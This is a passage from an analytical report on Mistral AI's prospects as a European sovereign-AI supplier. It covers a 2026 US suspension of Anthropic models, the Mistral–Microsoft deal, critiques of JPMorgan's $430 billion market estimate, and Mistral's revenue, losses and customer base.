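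The answers to all five questions are the same for the Chinese model and the Mistral model, and would be the same for an American open-weight model. Once the bank has a working copy, neither Beijing nor Paris can withdraw it by giving an order to the developer. Mistral's advantage over the Chinese developers must therefore come from other things, such as the bank's trust in how the model was trained, a supplier it can sue in a European court, and engineers who will come to its offices. The Commission's 2025 framework does give credit for European origin, based on where suppliers develop and train their models, but it applies only to the EU's own purchases.

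To have this control, the bank needs its own chips and people to run them. IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that if the bank disconnects the system from the internet entirely, it must also check on site that each software update is genuine and maintain the hardware itself. The developer can also stop publishing new versions, in which case the bank could keep running its model, but the model may fall behind.

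Mistral's cloud is a compromise. The bank's data stays in Europe with a European supplier, and the bank doesn't have to run a data centre. But Mistral owns or rents the computers, so the bank depends on Mistral to keep the service going.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Events soon showed how these arrangements differ. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos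 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Its other models remained available. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration.

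If the German bank had built its loan summaries on Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the summaries would have stopped that evening. Hosting the model in a European data centre would not have helped, because the order restricted who could use it. The bank would have had to wait, or switch to an older Anthropic model or another supplier. A downloaded Chinese model would have kept working, as would a Mistral model on the bank's servers or in Mistral's cloud.

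American customers also lost access to Fable 5. A bank in Ohio with an American supplier and American servers, operating under American law, had no foreign dependency, but the model still stopped working for it because it had no copy of the weights. For a single organisation, holding the weights can therefore matter more than the supplier's nationality. The supplier's location matters to a government because it can give orders to companies on its own territory, so France would much rather have Mistral in Paris than in California.

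The interruption was short, though, and affected only two models. A bank that used Mistral to avoid it would have escaped 19 days of falling back on an older Anthropic model, but it would have used a less powerful model for the rest of the year, if Szczepanski's *Mistral AI* (2026) is right that Mistral lags behind the industry's leaders. The article, dated 5 May, argues that Mistral turns this weakness into a commercial advantage by selling integration, local deployment and control over data. Accepting a weaker model to avoid interruptions may make sense for an army or an electricity grid, where any interruption is dangerous. It's less clear that it makes sense for loan summaries.

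If Washington issued a broader order suspending all of a supplier's models, or foreign access to American cloud services, the bank could not switch to last year's version. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as an escalation in America's use of export controls on AI. Before then, European buyers could treat a cut-off as a remote possibility, but the order showed that one could happen within hours and without a public explanation.

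The order came exactly a month after Benzinga reported on the JPMorgan note on 12 May, so the bank's analysts could not have used it as evidence. It does support their view that European companies have a reason to look for alternatives. The Commission had published its proposed law nine days before the order, and Irish lawyers writing on Mondaq thought the suspension did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy document could have. Days after the order, Mensch wrote on LinkedIn that Mistral exists to give everyone access to the best AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations", Observer reported.

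### How independent Mistral is

Mistral does best on law and weights. Its headquarters are in Paris, and the US government has no general power to order a French company to stop serving a German one. But Mistral also has a presence in the United States, which could give American authorities some leverage. The proposed Act would require a cloud provider at level 2 or above to legally, technically and organisationally separate its European parent company from its foreign subsidiaries, so Mistral would need to show it had done this.

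Medium 3.5, one of the two models in Mistral's agreement with Microsoft, is open-weight, like most of Mistral's models. A customer who has downloaded it can keep running it even if Mistral disappears, within the terms of the licence. Customers who use Mistral's closed models depend on their contracts with the company. Foreign companies also help develop the open models. Leevi Saari, who works on EU policy at the AI Now Institute, told Raconteur that one of Mistral's strengths is a deep partnership with Nvidia to develop such models.

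Chips are the clearest weakness. Mistral's data centres run on hardware from Nvidia, an American company subject to US export controls. On 19 November 2026, new US rules began requiring licences for exports of certain advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, The Straits Times reported. The US government said the rules were aimed at China's access to the technology, but they show that friendly countries can also face restrictions.

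This dependence would take longer to affect customers than dependence on an American model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day of the order. An export rule on chips would stop new deliveries, but the machines already in a data centre near Paris would keep working. Mistral would run short of chips when it tried to expand or replace ageing hardware, perhaps a year or two later. European customers would have that time to adjust, though they'd have few other places to buy comparable chips. A Chinese or American open-weight model on the bank's own servers has the same problem if those servers contain Nvidia chips.

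Ownership is harder to judge from outside. American venture firms, Nvidia and Microsoft own shares in Mistral, and South Korea's Samsung joined them in September 2026. The known non-European stakes are modest. Raconteur reported before the September round that Samsung was preparing to invest about €1 billion, which would buy just under 5% of a company valued at €21.3 billion. Microsoft invested €15 million in February 2024, less than 1% of Mistral's valuation at the time. The Dutch company ASML received a larger stake, about 11%, in 2025.

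Shareholding percentages alone do not show who controls Mistral, because its own proposal counts a decisive veto as control and the terms of the 2025 shares are not public. Still, there is no sign that an American or Korean shareholder can tell Mistral whom to serve. Mistral would probably meet the ownership requirements of both its own test and level 3 of the Commission's.

Mistral's cloud would not reach the top level of the Commission's 2025 framework, which allows no critical dependency outside the EU, because it relies on Nvidia chips. The same applies to any other supplier that runs large models on those chips. But under the 2026 proposal the chips would not affect the level, and Mistral's cloud might reach a high one if its software and staff met the other conditions.

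### The agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft and Mistral announced a much closer partnership on 21 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back. Dastin reported for Reuters that Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, though Mensch declined to give specifics. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest chips. Microsoft will use part of this capacity to serve its own customers, and users of Azure, its cloud platform, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres.

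Microsoft bought no new shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, interprets this as a cautious response to EU competition officials, who had already examined the relationship between the two companies. Microsoft is like a large tenant. It can't give Mistral's managers orders as an owner could, but a company that has built data centres for one big tenant will be reluctant to offend it. How much influence this gives Microsoft depends on its share of the capacity, which neither company has published.

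The agreement also makes Microsoft a distributor. Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, a model for reading documents, are available in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) describe three ways to run the models: in Microsoft's public cloud, on local machines connected to it, and on local machines with no connection at all. The local versions use Azure Local, Microsoft software that runs in a customer's own data centre.

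Saari sees the partnership mainly as protection for Microsoft. He told Raconteur that Mistral gives Microsoft a "sovereignty buffer", which helps it keep European customers who might otherwise leave. A regulated company worried about American suppliers can now choose a French model and stay on Azure. Richard Windsor, founder of the research firm Radio Free Mobile, similarly thinks Microsoft is securing a place in the European sovereign AI market "when and if it emerges". Saari still calls Mistral the best-integrated European champion. He thinks critics are wrong to compare its models only on raw performance, because Mistral competes on cost, industrial integration and customer control.

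The French technology site Clubic makes the harsher charge that Microsoft is selling as sovereign something that does not meet France's official standard. Its article *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* measures the deal against SecNumCloud, a set of requirements from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Since 2022, SecNumCloud has required providers to show that no foreign authority can force them to hand over data without the customer's knowledge. Ordinary Azure can't meet that condition, wherever the servers are, because Microsoft is an American company. Clubic concludes that the agreement changes nothing for hospitals, public authorities and other organisations that must use a "trusted cloud".

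SecNumCloud allows some American involvement. S3NS, a joint venture of the French company Thales and Google Cloud, obtained the qualification in December 2025. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created with Microsoft for the same purpose, was still waiting for it in July, according to Clubic. The French authorities test for protection from foreign law, which a French-run company can have even with an American partner. Under the SecNumCloud rule, the obstacle to using Mistral's models for sensitive work is the standard Azure service around them, not the models themselves.

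Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered the general worry in a joint interview with Mensch. He told Reuters that putting Mistral's models on Azure Local and on Mistral's own computers would combine American and European technology in a way that provides "continuous and assured access". Mensch said the two companies were working on "closing the gap on the infrastructure side in Europe". He has also defended the deal on commercial grounds. Realtid's *Microsoft i miljardavtal med europeisk AI-utmanare* quotes him as saying "Distribution is king" and reports that two-thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft.

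Smith's promise is believable for the fully disconnected version. The bank would run the model on its own machines with no link to Microsoft, so an order from Washington could stop future updates and support but would not immediately stop the model. The promise is weaker for Foundry and Copilot Studio in the public cloud, where Microsoft runs the service and has to obey American orders, as Anthropic did. The weights of Medium 3.5 would remain available elsewhere, but the bank would have to move its applications to another platform, which could take months if it had built them around Microsoft's tools.

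Azure Local with a connection to the cloud falls somewhere between the two, depending on how long it can run if Microsoft cuts it off. Mistral's French data centres are safer from an American order than Microsoft's, but an Azure customer using them still relies on Microsoft for part of the service.

The proposed EU law would also treat these routes differently. A public body that used Mistral's models through Azure would have an American cloud provider, which could not reach level 3 unless the Commission recognised the United States. One condition for recognition is that the country cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The June order would make it hard to argue that the United States meets this condition, even though the order was addressed to a model developer. Smith had complained about American policy less than two weeks before the Mistral announcement. "What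 we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules", he told Fortune (2026), adding that businesses can't plan without rules.

Two-thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft. For them, adding a Mistral model on Azure has little effect on their dependence on the United States. To reduce it, they would still have to move the model, and the applications built on it, to machines that they or a European supplier control.

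## What the $430 billion market estimate measures

JPMorgan estimates that customers will spend $430 billion by 2030 on the kinds of products Mistral sells, whichever company they buy them from. The estimate covers much more than sovereign AI, because its main drivers are enterprise AI spending and European demand for AI cloud services. A Spanish retailer's payments to OpenAI for a customer service chatbot would normally count towards such a total, even if the retailer has no interest in a European supplier.

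The part of the market that requires a European supplier is much smaller. Surveys, independent forecasts and the current sales of European cloud companies suggest tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030, with a wide margin of error.

### Total, serviceable and obtainable markets

A total addressable market (TAM) includes every customer a company could in principle compete for, so investors usually narrow it twice. The serviceable market leaves out customers the company can't supply, such as those it has no suitable product for or those in countries where it doesn't operate. The obtainable market is the part of that market the company can realistically expect to win from competitors.

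Mistral's total addressable market might include what a hospital in Texas spends on AI. If the hospital insists on a supplier with local staff and Mistral has none there, that money is outside its serviceable market. The serviceable market would include spending by a Dutch insurer that would consider Mistral but also has offers from Google and Anthropic. If Mistral can expect to win one in ten such insurers, its obtainable market includes about a tenth of what they spend.

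Competitors' TAMs overlap, so adding them up would count some spending more than once. The Dutch insurer's budget, for example, could be part of both Mistral's $430 billion and the $700 billion or more that JPMorgan estimated for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure may be larger partly because OpenAI also sells to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that the analysts listed its "consumer focus" among the strengths that could open up the larger market.

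### Two ways to estimate a market

Analysts can start with total spending and narrow it down. McKinsey's *The sovereign AI agenda* estimates the worldwide market for sovereign AI in this way. The consulting firm expects the world to spend $600–800 billion on AI applications and models in 2030 and $700 billion on infrastructure, or $1.3–1.5 trillion in all. It thinks the public sector and regulated industries could move up to 40% of AI work to sovereign environments. The firm's own model is probably more detailed, but simple multiplication gives much the same result:

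- 40% of $1.5 trillion is $600 billion, which is the figure McKinsey published.
- 40% of $1.3 trillion is $520 billion.
- 30% of $1.3–1.5 trillion is $390–450 billion.

A second article, McKinsey's *Sovereign AI*, gives a share of 30–40% and a market of $500–600 billion. The market range fits a 40% share much better than a 30% share. Lowering the share from 40% to 30% would cut the estimate by up to $150 billion.

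This method can also count money twice. When a bank pays a model developer and the developer spends part of the payment on chips, the total may include both transactions. JPMorgan's estimate could have a similar problem, because companies buy some of their enterprise AI through the cloud.

The alternative is to multiply the number of possible customers by what each would pay. At the February 2026 rate, Mistral's enterprise customers paid it an average of at most $3.8 million a year (95% of $400 million, divided by more than 100 customers). If 3,000 European companies and public bodies (an invented number) were possible customers for a contract of that size, the market would be worth $11.4 billion a year.

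At the same price, it would take about 113,000 such customers for Mistral's market to reach $430 billion. If the average contract grew tenfold, it would still take 11,300. Spending per customer may well rise that much as AI takes over more work, but the estimate depends on that increase. JPMorgan probably started from total spending, since the drivers Benzinga reported are spending categories rather than customer counts.

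### The estimate next to European AI spending

The research firm IDC expects European spending on AI from all suppliers to grow 33.7% a year from 2025 and reach $290 billion in 2029 (La Croce, 2026, *European AI Spending to Reach $290 Billion by 2029*). Another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $388 billion in 2030. JPMorgan's $430 billion estimate of Mistral's market is 11% larger.

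The bank may have counted enterprise spending outside Europe, which would be reasonable because about 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from there. It may also have included cloud services that IDC leaves out, or expected faster growth. An 11% difference is small for forecasts of this kind. IDC's *European AI Spending to Reach $144 Billion by 2028* (2025) put 2028 spending at $144.6 billion, but the forecast IDC published a year later implies about $217 billion if growth is even, 50% more.

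IDC also expects European spending on all public cloud services to reach $452 billion in 2029 (*European Public Cloud Spending Holds Strong Amid U.S. Tariffs*, 2025). That forecast overlaps with the one for AI, because companies run much of their AI in the cloud. The research firm Gartner (2025) projected total European IT spending of $1.4 trillion in 2026. If JPMorgan's $430 billion were all European, it would equal almost a third of that total.

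Mistral's February recurring revenue of $400 million is about 0.09% of $430 billion, and $1 billion would be about 0.23%. A 1% share would bring in $4.3 billion a year, nearly eleven times the February figure. But the size of the market gives customers no reason to choose Mistral, and the same calculation applies to many other companies.

Mistral's advantage should be greatest among customers who insist on a European supplier. Nobody knows how much of the $430 billion they will spend, or how much of the total is European. The percentages in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

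| Share of European spending that insists on a European supplier | If all $430 billion is European | If half is European |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 15% | $64.5 billion | $32.3 billion |
| 30% | $129 billion | $64.5 billion |

With $1 billion in sales to these customers, Mistral would have 9.3% of the smallest market in the table and 0.8% of the largest. A 9.3% share would be a strong position for a company competing with SAP, Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud, Nebius and others, while 0.8% would be a minor one. These market sizes don't limit Mistral's total sales, because it can also win customers who don't care where a supplier comes from.

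### Forecasts of sovereign spending

Several organisations have estimated spending on sovereign technology more directly. Gartner (2026) forecasts the market for sovereign cloud infrastructure, and Deloitte has predicted how much governments and companies will commit to sovereign AI computing. *Sovereign AI*, a report by the consulting firm Accenture (Wood, Rich et al.), cites the investment bank Oppenheimer's estimate of the market for sovereign AI infrastructure.

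| Source | Amount | Place and year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $12.6 billion | Europe, 2026 | Sovereign cloud infrastructure, for AI or anything else |
| Gartner | $23.1 billion | Europe, 2027 | The same |
| Oppenheimer | $120 billion | Europe, no year given | Potential market for sovereign AI infrastructure |
| Deloitte | over $100 billion | World, 2026 | Commitments to build sovereign AI computing |
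| McKinsey | $500–600 billion | World, 2030 | AI spending that sovereignty requirements could influence |

The European forecasts are far below $430 billion. Gartner expects its figure for Europe to grow by about 84% in 2027. If that pace continued for three more years, which would be exceptional, the market would reach about $143 billion in 2030, a third of JPMorgan's figure. Much of that would pay for ordinary computing such as databases and email. But Gartner counts only rented infrastructure, and Mistral also sells models, software and engineering work.

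Worldwide figures include a lot of money that Mistral has little chance of winning. Of the $80 billion that Gartner expects the world to spend on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026, $47 billion is in China and $16 billion is in North America. The market for renting AI computing power is still small. Gartner (2026) separately forecasts that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure designed for AI will be about $42 billion in 2026, with $23.3 billion for running models and $19 billion for training them.

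McKinsey's total is the only one above JPMorgan's, and it uses the loosest definition. It covers AI spending that sovereignty requirements "could" influence, and a customer can meet such requirements with an American product. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and Microsoft offers a disconnected version of Azure Local. Asplund argues in *$100B sovereign AI boom* that the big American cloud companies are now among the main beneficiaries of sovereign AI. Their customers keep data at home and satisfy local rules while buying from the suppliers they had wanted to depend on less.

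### What European suppliers sell today

European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The market was worth €61 billion in 2024, so they earned about €9 billion. Their sales more than tripled over those seven years, but the market grew sixfold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google gained most from that growth, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, each had 2% of the market.

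Some customers buy from a European supplier because it is cheap or nearby, and others might prefer one but can't find the service they need, so the 15% share doesn't show how many insist on one. Still, the 15% row of the illustration above is roughly what European suppliers would get if they did as well in AI as they do in the cloud. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, doubts they can do much better. American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone challenging their lead.

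Sales at OVHcloud, one of the few sizeable European cloud companies, show no rush to local suppliers either. Its revenue rose 6% to €275.3 million in the quarter to November 2025, and it expected growth of 5–7% for the year, according to TelecomTV's *Signs of life in Europe’s sovereign cloud sector* (2026). Synergy expected the European cloud market to grow around 24% in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reported that worldwide cloud revenue was up 35% in the first quarter of 2026.

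OVHcloud is an imperfect guide to Mistral's prospects, because it is an established company with a broad business and its figures predate the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It also signed customers with strict security requirements that quarter, including the clearing house LCH. Nebius, which specialises in AI, was among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers in early 2026. But it also serves customers outside Europe, and its growth probably reflects a shortage of AI computing power more than a wish for European control.

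### Where "more than 60%" may come from

JPMorgan's figure for the share of European enterprises that plan to spend more on sovereign AI within two years is close to the 60% in Accenture's survey. The share was higher in some countries, at 73% in Germany, 71% in Italy and 64% in Switzerland.

Accenture surveyed 1,928 organisations in 28 countries in July and August 2025. Ten of the countries were European: Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The respondents were senior technology and policy leaders in companies and the public sector. Accenture has not said how many of them were European.

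Wood and colleagues report that every organisation in their survey already considered sovereignty highly or critically important to its technology. This seriously limits how far the 60% figure can be generalised, and the figure for all European enterprises is probably lower. Even in this sample, about 40% did not report a plan to spend more.

The 60% figure also depends on how the question was worded. Wood and colleagues give the wording of several questions but not this one. Irish Tech News reported that 54% of Irish organisations planned to invest more in "sovereignty measures", which covered cloud, AI, data and security. If Accenture asked all its respondents the same question, some of the 60% may have been thinking of better encryption or local data storage, not AI.

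JPMorgan may have used a Gartner (2025) survey instead, but Accenture's is the more likely source because it matches both the subject and the two-year period in Benzinga's article. Gartner asked 241 technology leaders in Western Europe about the cloud, and 61% said that geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional providers. That result fits the phrase "more than 60%", but the question was about cloud suppliers, not AI budgets.

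Accenture sells sovereign AI projects, which it provides with Nebius and the Swedish company Telia Cygate, so it benefits when executives believe that their competitors are spending more on sovereign AI. This commercial interest doesn't make the survey wrong. In February 2026, after the survey but before JPMorgan's note, Accenture also announced a partnership with Mistral. The two companies develop and sell AI products together, and Accenture uses Mistral's models itself. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, so it can earn money whichever supplier a client chooses.

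### Why a plan to spend more is not an amount

A survey of this kind measures how many organisations plan to spend more, but not how much more. If six out of ten companies plan to raise their budgets, the result is 60%. The market grows by €60,000 if each of the six goes from €50,000 to €60,000, and by €270 million if each goes from €5 million to €50 million.

Many companies also plan to spend more on AI overall. Outsourcing Today's *Accenture Study* reports that 81% of European business leaders expected to increase their AI investment over the next 12 months. The two surveys had different samples and time periods, so their results are not directly comparable. But a company that raises its total AI budget will often raise its sovereign AI spending too, without moving any work away from an American supplier.

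Other answers from Accenture's survey suggest how much of the market might go to European suppliers. European organisations thought 36% of their AI projects and data needed a sovereign approach. 57% were considering both European and non-European suppliers, and 65% said they could not stay competitive without technology from outside Europe. According to Irish Tech News, 26% were considering local providers, apparently without foreign ones.

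If that 26% bought the sovereign 36% of their AI from European suppliers, and all organisations had equal budgets, about 9% of spending would be reserved for European suppliers, or roughly $40 billion of the $430 billion. This crude estimate is too high if part of the $430 billion lies outside Europe or if other organisations care less about sovereignty than those in the sample. It is too low if the organisations that mix suppliers also reserve some of their work for European ones.

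### What customers bought in 2026

Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than survey answers, but few of Mistral's have a published price. In September 2026 the French government agreed to spend €6 million over 2026 and 2027 on pilot projects in several ministries, according to KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères*. Mistral will send engineers to help the ministries defend against cyberattacks, process large numbers of similar court cases and detect fraud. The most sensitive data can stay in the government's own data centres.

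France is Mistral's home country and an indirect shareholder, yet its non-exclusive contract, worth €3 million a year, equals less than 1% of Mistral's recurring revenue in February. The state also has other business with Mistral. In June the government gave two million public employees access to an assistant developed with the company, and other public bodies have their own agreements.

France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement in January, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The agreement lets the ministry and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services on French infrastructure. It runs for three years and its value is undisclosed, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Szczepanski reported that in May Mistral announced a partnership with Caisse des Dépôts,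 a state-owned financial institution. The partnership includes computing capacity as well as models and expertise.

Companies have signed up too. Airbus made an agreement with Mistral for aerospace in May and extended it to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Airbus presumably found the aerospace work useful, or at least promising, before extending the agreement. It makes military aircraft and is partly state-owned, so it has more reason than most companies to want a European supplier.

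The largest known commitment comes from an American company, Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to pay billions of dollars for computing capacity. Only part of that sum reflects demand for sovereignty. According to Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, Microsoft described the arrangement as one option among several, not as its standard sovereign product. Patience thinks Microsoft wanted capacity and a wider choice of models as much as sovereignty.

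### Whether the market will appear

Technology analyst Richard Windsor spoke of Microsoft supplying a European sovereign AI market "when and if it emerges", and McKinsey's survey supports his caution. Most enterprise leaders in the survey called sovereign AI strategically important, but they still chose suppliers mainly on price, performance and reliability. They also thought sovereign products cost 10–30% more than global ones. Most had sovereign AI in their plans for 2026, but few had a budget or a list of the work they would move.

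New EU rules may not force buyers to hurry. Analysts quoted in *EU’s cloud sovereignty push leaves room for US hyperscalers* (2026) expect a gradual shift, because the Commission's proposed cloud law would let American companies keep supplying much of the market. In *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe’s Technology Strategy*, Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues describe a survey from April and May 2026 in which European companies broadly agreed that sovereignty matters but differed sharply on what it should achieve. That disagreement makes it hard to sell them all the same product.

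Some demand already exists, however. Mistral's main customers so far are regulated industries, French companies, defence firms and public bodies, Raconteur reported. These are much the same groups that Gartner expects to lead spending on sovereign cloud services. Arndt Schwaiger, an AI entrepreneur, told Raconteur that European origin "is becoming a genuine asset". Mistral said its business tripled in the first 100 days of Donald Trump's second term, according to Asplund. This suggests that political tension brings in customers, but Mistral was growing from a very small base and demand for all kinds of AI was rising at the time.

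Windsor is probably too sceptical about governments, defence and banking, where organisations are already buying. His doubt is more persuasive for ordinary companies, which make up much of the enterprise spending in JPMorgan's estimate. Sales in 2026 can't show whether he is right about them, because McKinsey found that moving to a sovereign cloud or AI system typically takes three to four years. A company that decided to leave its American supplier after the June withdrawal might not finish until 2029 or 2030.

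## Mistral's revenue and the price investors pay for it

The $400 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in JPMorgan's note is Mistral's annualized rate of sales at the start of 2026. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about half that. At the time of the note, Mistral's valuation was about 34 times its ARR, a higher multiple than Anthropic's or Cohere's, and the company was not yet profitable.

### From monthly sales to ARR

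The figure Mensch gave the Financial Times in February 2026 was the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Sacra, which researches private companies, also estimates $400 million for January 2026, but its estimate may be based on what Mensch said, as JPMorgan's figure probably is.

Outside reporting gives some support to Mensch's starting point of $20 million a year earlier. Early in 2025, sources told the Financial Times that ARR was in the tens of millions, according to the headline summary of its article *Mistral AI, seen as Europe's great hope for AI, is losing ground*. Revenue in 2024 was reportedly well short of $50 million, according to Forbes' *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026).

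ARR equals a year's revenue only if sales stay level. In a fast-growing company the latest month is much larger than the earlier ones, so ARR runs ahead of what the company has earned. Mensch's two figures imply monthly sales of $1.7 million in January 2025 and $33.3 million in January 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that sales rose by the same amount every month, about $2.6 million:

| Month | Sales in the month | ARR | Revenue since 1 January 2025 |
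|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1.7 million | $20 million | $1.7 million |
| April 2025 | $9.6 million | $115 million | $22.5 million |
| July 2025 | $17.5 million | $210 million | $67.1 million |
| October 2025 | $25.4 million | $305 million | $135.4 million |
| December 2025 | $30.7 million | $368 million | $194.2 million |
| January 2026 | $33.3 million | $400 million | $227.5 million |

The 2025 total of $194 million is close to the $200 million that Forbes reports, so the two published figures are consistent. If sales had instead grown by a steady 28% a month, they would also have risen twentyfold, but 2025 revenue would have been only $112 million. If Forbes is right, Mistral won much of its new business fairly early in the year, and its percentage growth was slowing by the end of it.

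### What a company may count

No accounting standard defines ARR. Strict companies count only revenue from subscriptions and contracts they expect to continue. Others also count usage fees, which customers can cut at any time, or engineers' project work, or even hardware. Two companies with identical sales can therefore report very different ARR.

Mensch's formula apparently includes everything Mistral sold in the month. If $5 million of January's sales had come from a one-off engineering project (an invented figure), the formula would count it twelve times. Without it, ARR would be $340 million. Mistral does sell such work, according to Forbes, which attributes a chunk of its revenue to consulting deals. Maddyness also lists model licences, business subscriptions to Mistral's assistant and consumer subscriptions as sources of revenue.

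Signed contracts add to the confusion. In September 2025 Mistral had client contracts worth €350 million a year, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. BeBeez put their annual value at more than €300 million (about $350 million at the time), and Maddyness later described €300 million as ARR. If that was ARR by Mensch's February formula, and January's figure was just above $400 million, Mistral grew by only about a seventh in four months. More likely, the September figure included contracts that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for.

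### Losses and missing accounts

Mistral was not profitable in April 2026 because it spent heavily on computing power and data, Forbes reported. The size of its losses is unknown. French companies normally file annual accounts, but none that give Mistral's revenue or loss appear to be public.

One company's accounts might not show the whole business. *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), a notice in BODACC, the French official bulletin of company announcements, registers a business called Mistral Compute 9, with €1 of capital, a single shareholder and Mensch as its president. Its purpose is to buy, rent out and maintain computing equipment for AI. The number in its name suggests there are others like it. Only consolidated accounts, which treat a group as one business, would include all their costs.

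Capital spending gives a rough idea of how much cash Mistral needs. In January 2026, Mistral set aside €1 billion (about $1.2 billion) for capital spending, according to Maddyness, which was around three times its ARR at the time. The loss would be smaller than the cash spent, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. Chips bought for €1 billion and used for five years would add about €200 million to each year's costs.

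### Depending on about a hundred customers

JPMorgan reports that 95% of Mistral's revenue came from enterprises, so about $380 million of the $400 million came from organisations and $20 million from everyone else. Governments presumably count as enterprises, since the remaining 5% is too small to include much government revenue. If the $20 million all came from individuals paying the $14 a month that Sacra lists for Mistral's assistant, that would be only about 119,000 subscribers.

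A consumer business gains and loses subscribers one at a time. Mistral depends on decisions by little more than a hundred large customers, and each decision can take a long time. The French bank BNP Paribas had its first uses for Mistral's models in September 2023 but did not sign a multi-year agreement for the whole group until July 2024, according to BNP Paribas' *We intend to make artificial intelligence accessible*. By then the two companies had worked together for most of a year. Selling in this way also takes staff. The hiring tracker Zeki Data found that a third of Mistral's 168 open positions were in sales to enterprises and related work, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

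A few delayed contracts could push Mistral below a year-end target, even if the customers still intend to buy. LightOn, a much smaller French AI company, missed its 2024 revenue target because customers signed some contracts later than expected, according to Zawya's *France's LightOn lags 2024 revenue target in first results post-IPO*. Unlike Mistral, LightOn is publicly traded, and its shares fell 7.4% on the news.

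Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers were on "very large strategic" deals running for several years. Airbus signed for five years in May 2026, according to Bug's *Zašto se tako malo priča o Mistralu koji razvija europski digitalni suverenitet?* The September 2025 figures also suggest long contracts. BeBeez reported contracts worth €1.4 billion in total since Mistral's launch, about 4.7 years of the €300 million annual value. Long contracts provide more dependable revenue than usage fees, though much depends on whether customers can leave early.

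Janiewicz also argued that these deals help Mistral earn more revenue relative to the cost of serving each customer than laboratories that pursue short pilot projects. The claim is plausible, but she is in charge of selling the deals, and Mistral has published no figures to support it.

The share of Mistral's revenue that comes from its largest customers is mostly unknown. *The April 2023 Founding That Shook European Tech* (2025), a profile on a little-known website, reports that the shipping company CMA CGM committed €100 million over five years. If that is correct and the payments are even, they come to about $23 million a year, or nearly 6% of the February ARR. Mistral would need about six average enterprise customers to replace that revenue.

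### Customers that own shares

ASML and BNP Paribas both buy from Mistral and own part of it. Samsung may soon do both too. It led the September 2026 round, and Mensch expects Mistral to work with Samsung much as it already works with ASML on manufacturing, according to Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI* (2026).

A shareholder's purchases are weaker evidence of demand than other customers' purchases, because the shareholder also gains when Mistral looks successful. If ASML bought an extra $1 million of services a year and other investors valued Mistral at 34 times its ARR, Mistral's valuation would rise by $34 million and ASML's 11.1% stake would gain about $3.8 million on paper. ASML said in 2025 that the collaboration would be "value enhancing to Mistral AI". This doesn't mean that ASML bought products it didn't need. A chip-machine maker has plenty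 of uses for AI, and BNP Paribas has about 100 uses for Mistral's models. But as far as is known, neither Mistral nor JPMorgan has said how much of the revenue comes from shareholders.

Microsoft is a small shareholder in Mistral and could become its largest customer by far. In July 2026 it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure. Microsoft is renting chips, unlike most of the customers behind the February figure. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) notes that AI developers have begun selling computing power to others because advanced chips are scarce. If the deal were worth $2 billion over four years (both numbers are invented), it would bring in $500 million a year, more than Mistral's ARR in January.

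### Three versions of a billion

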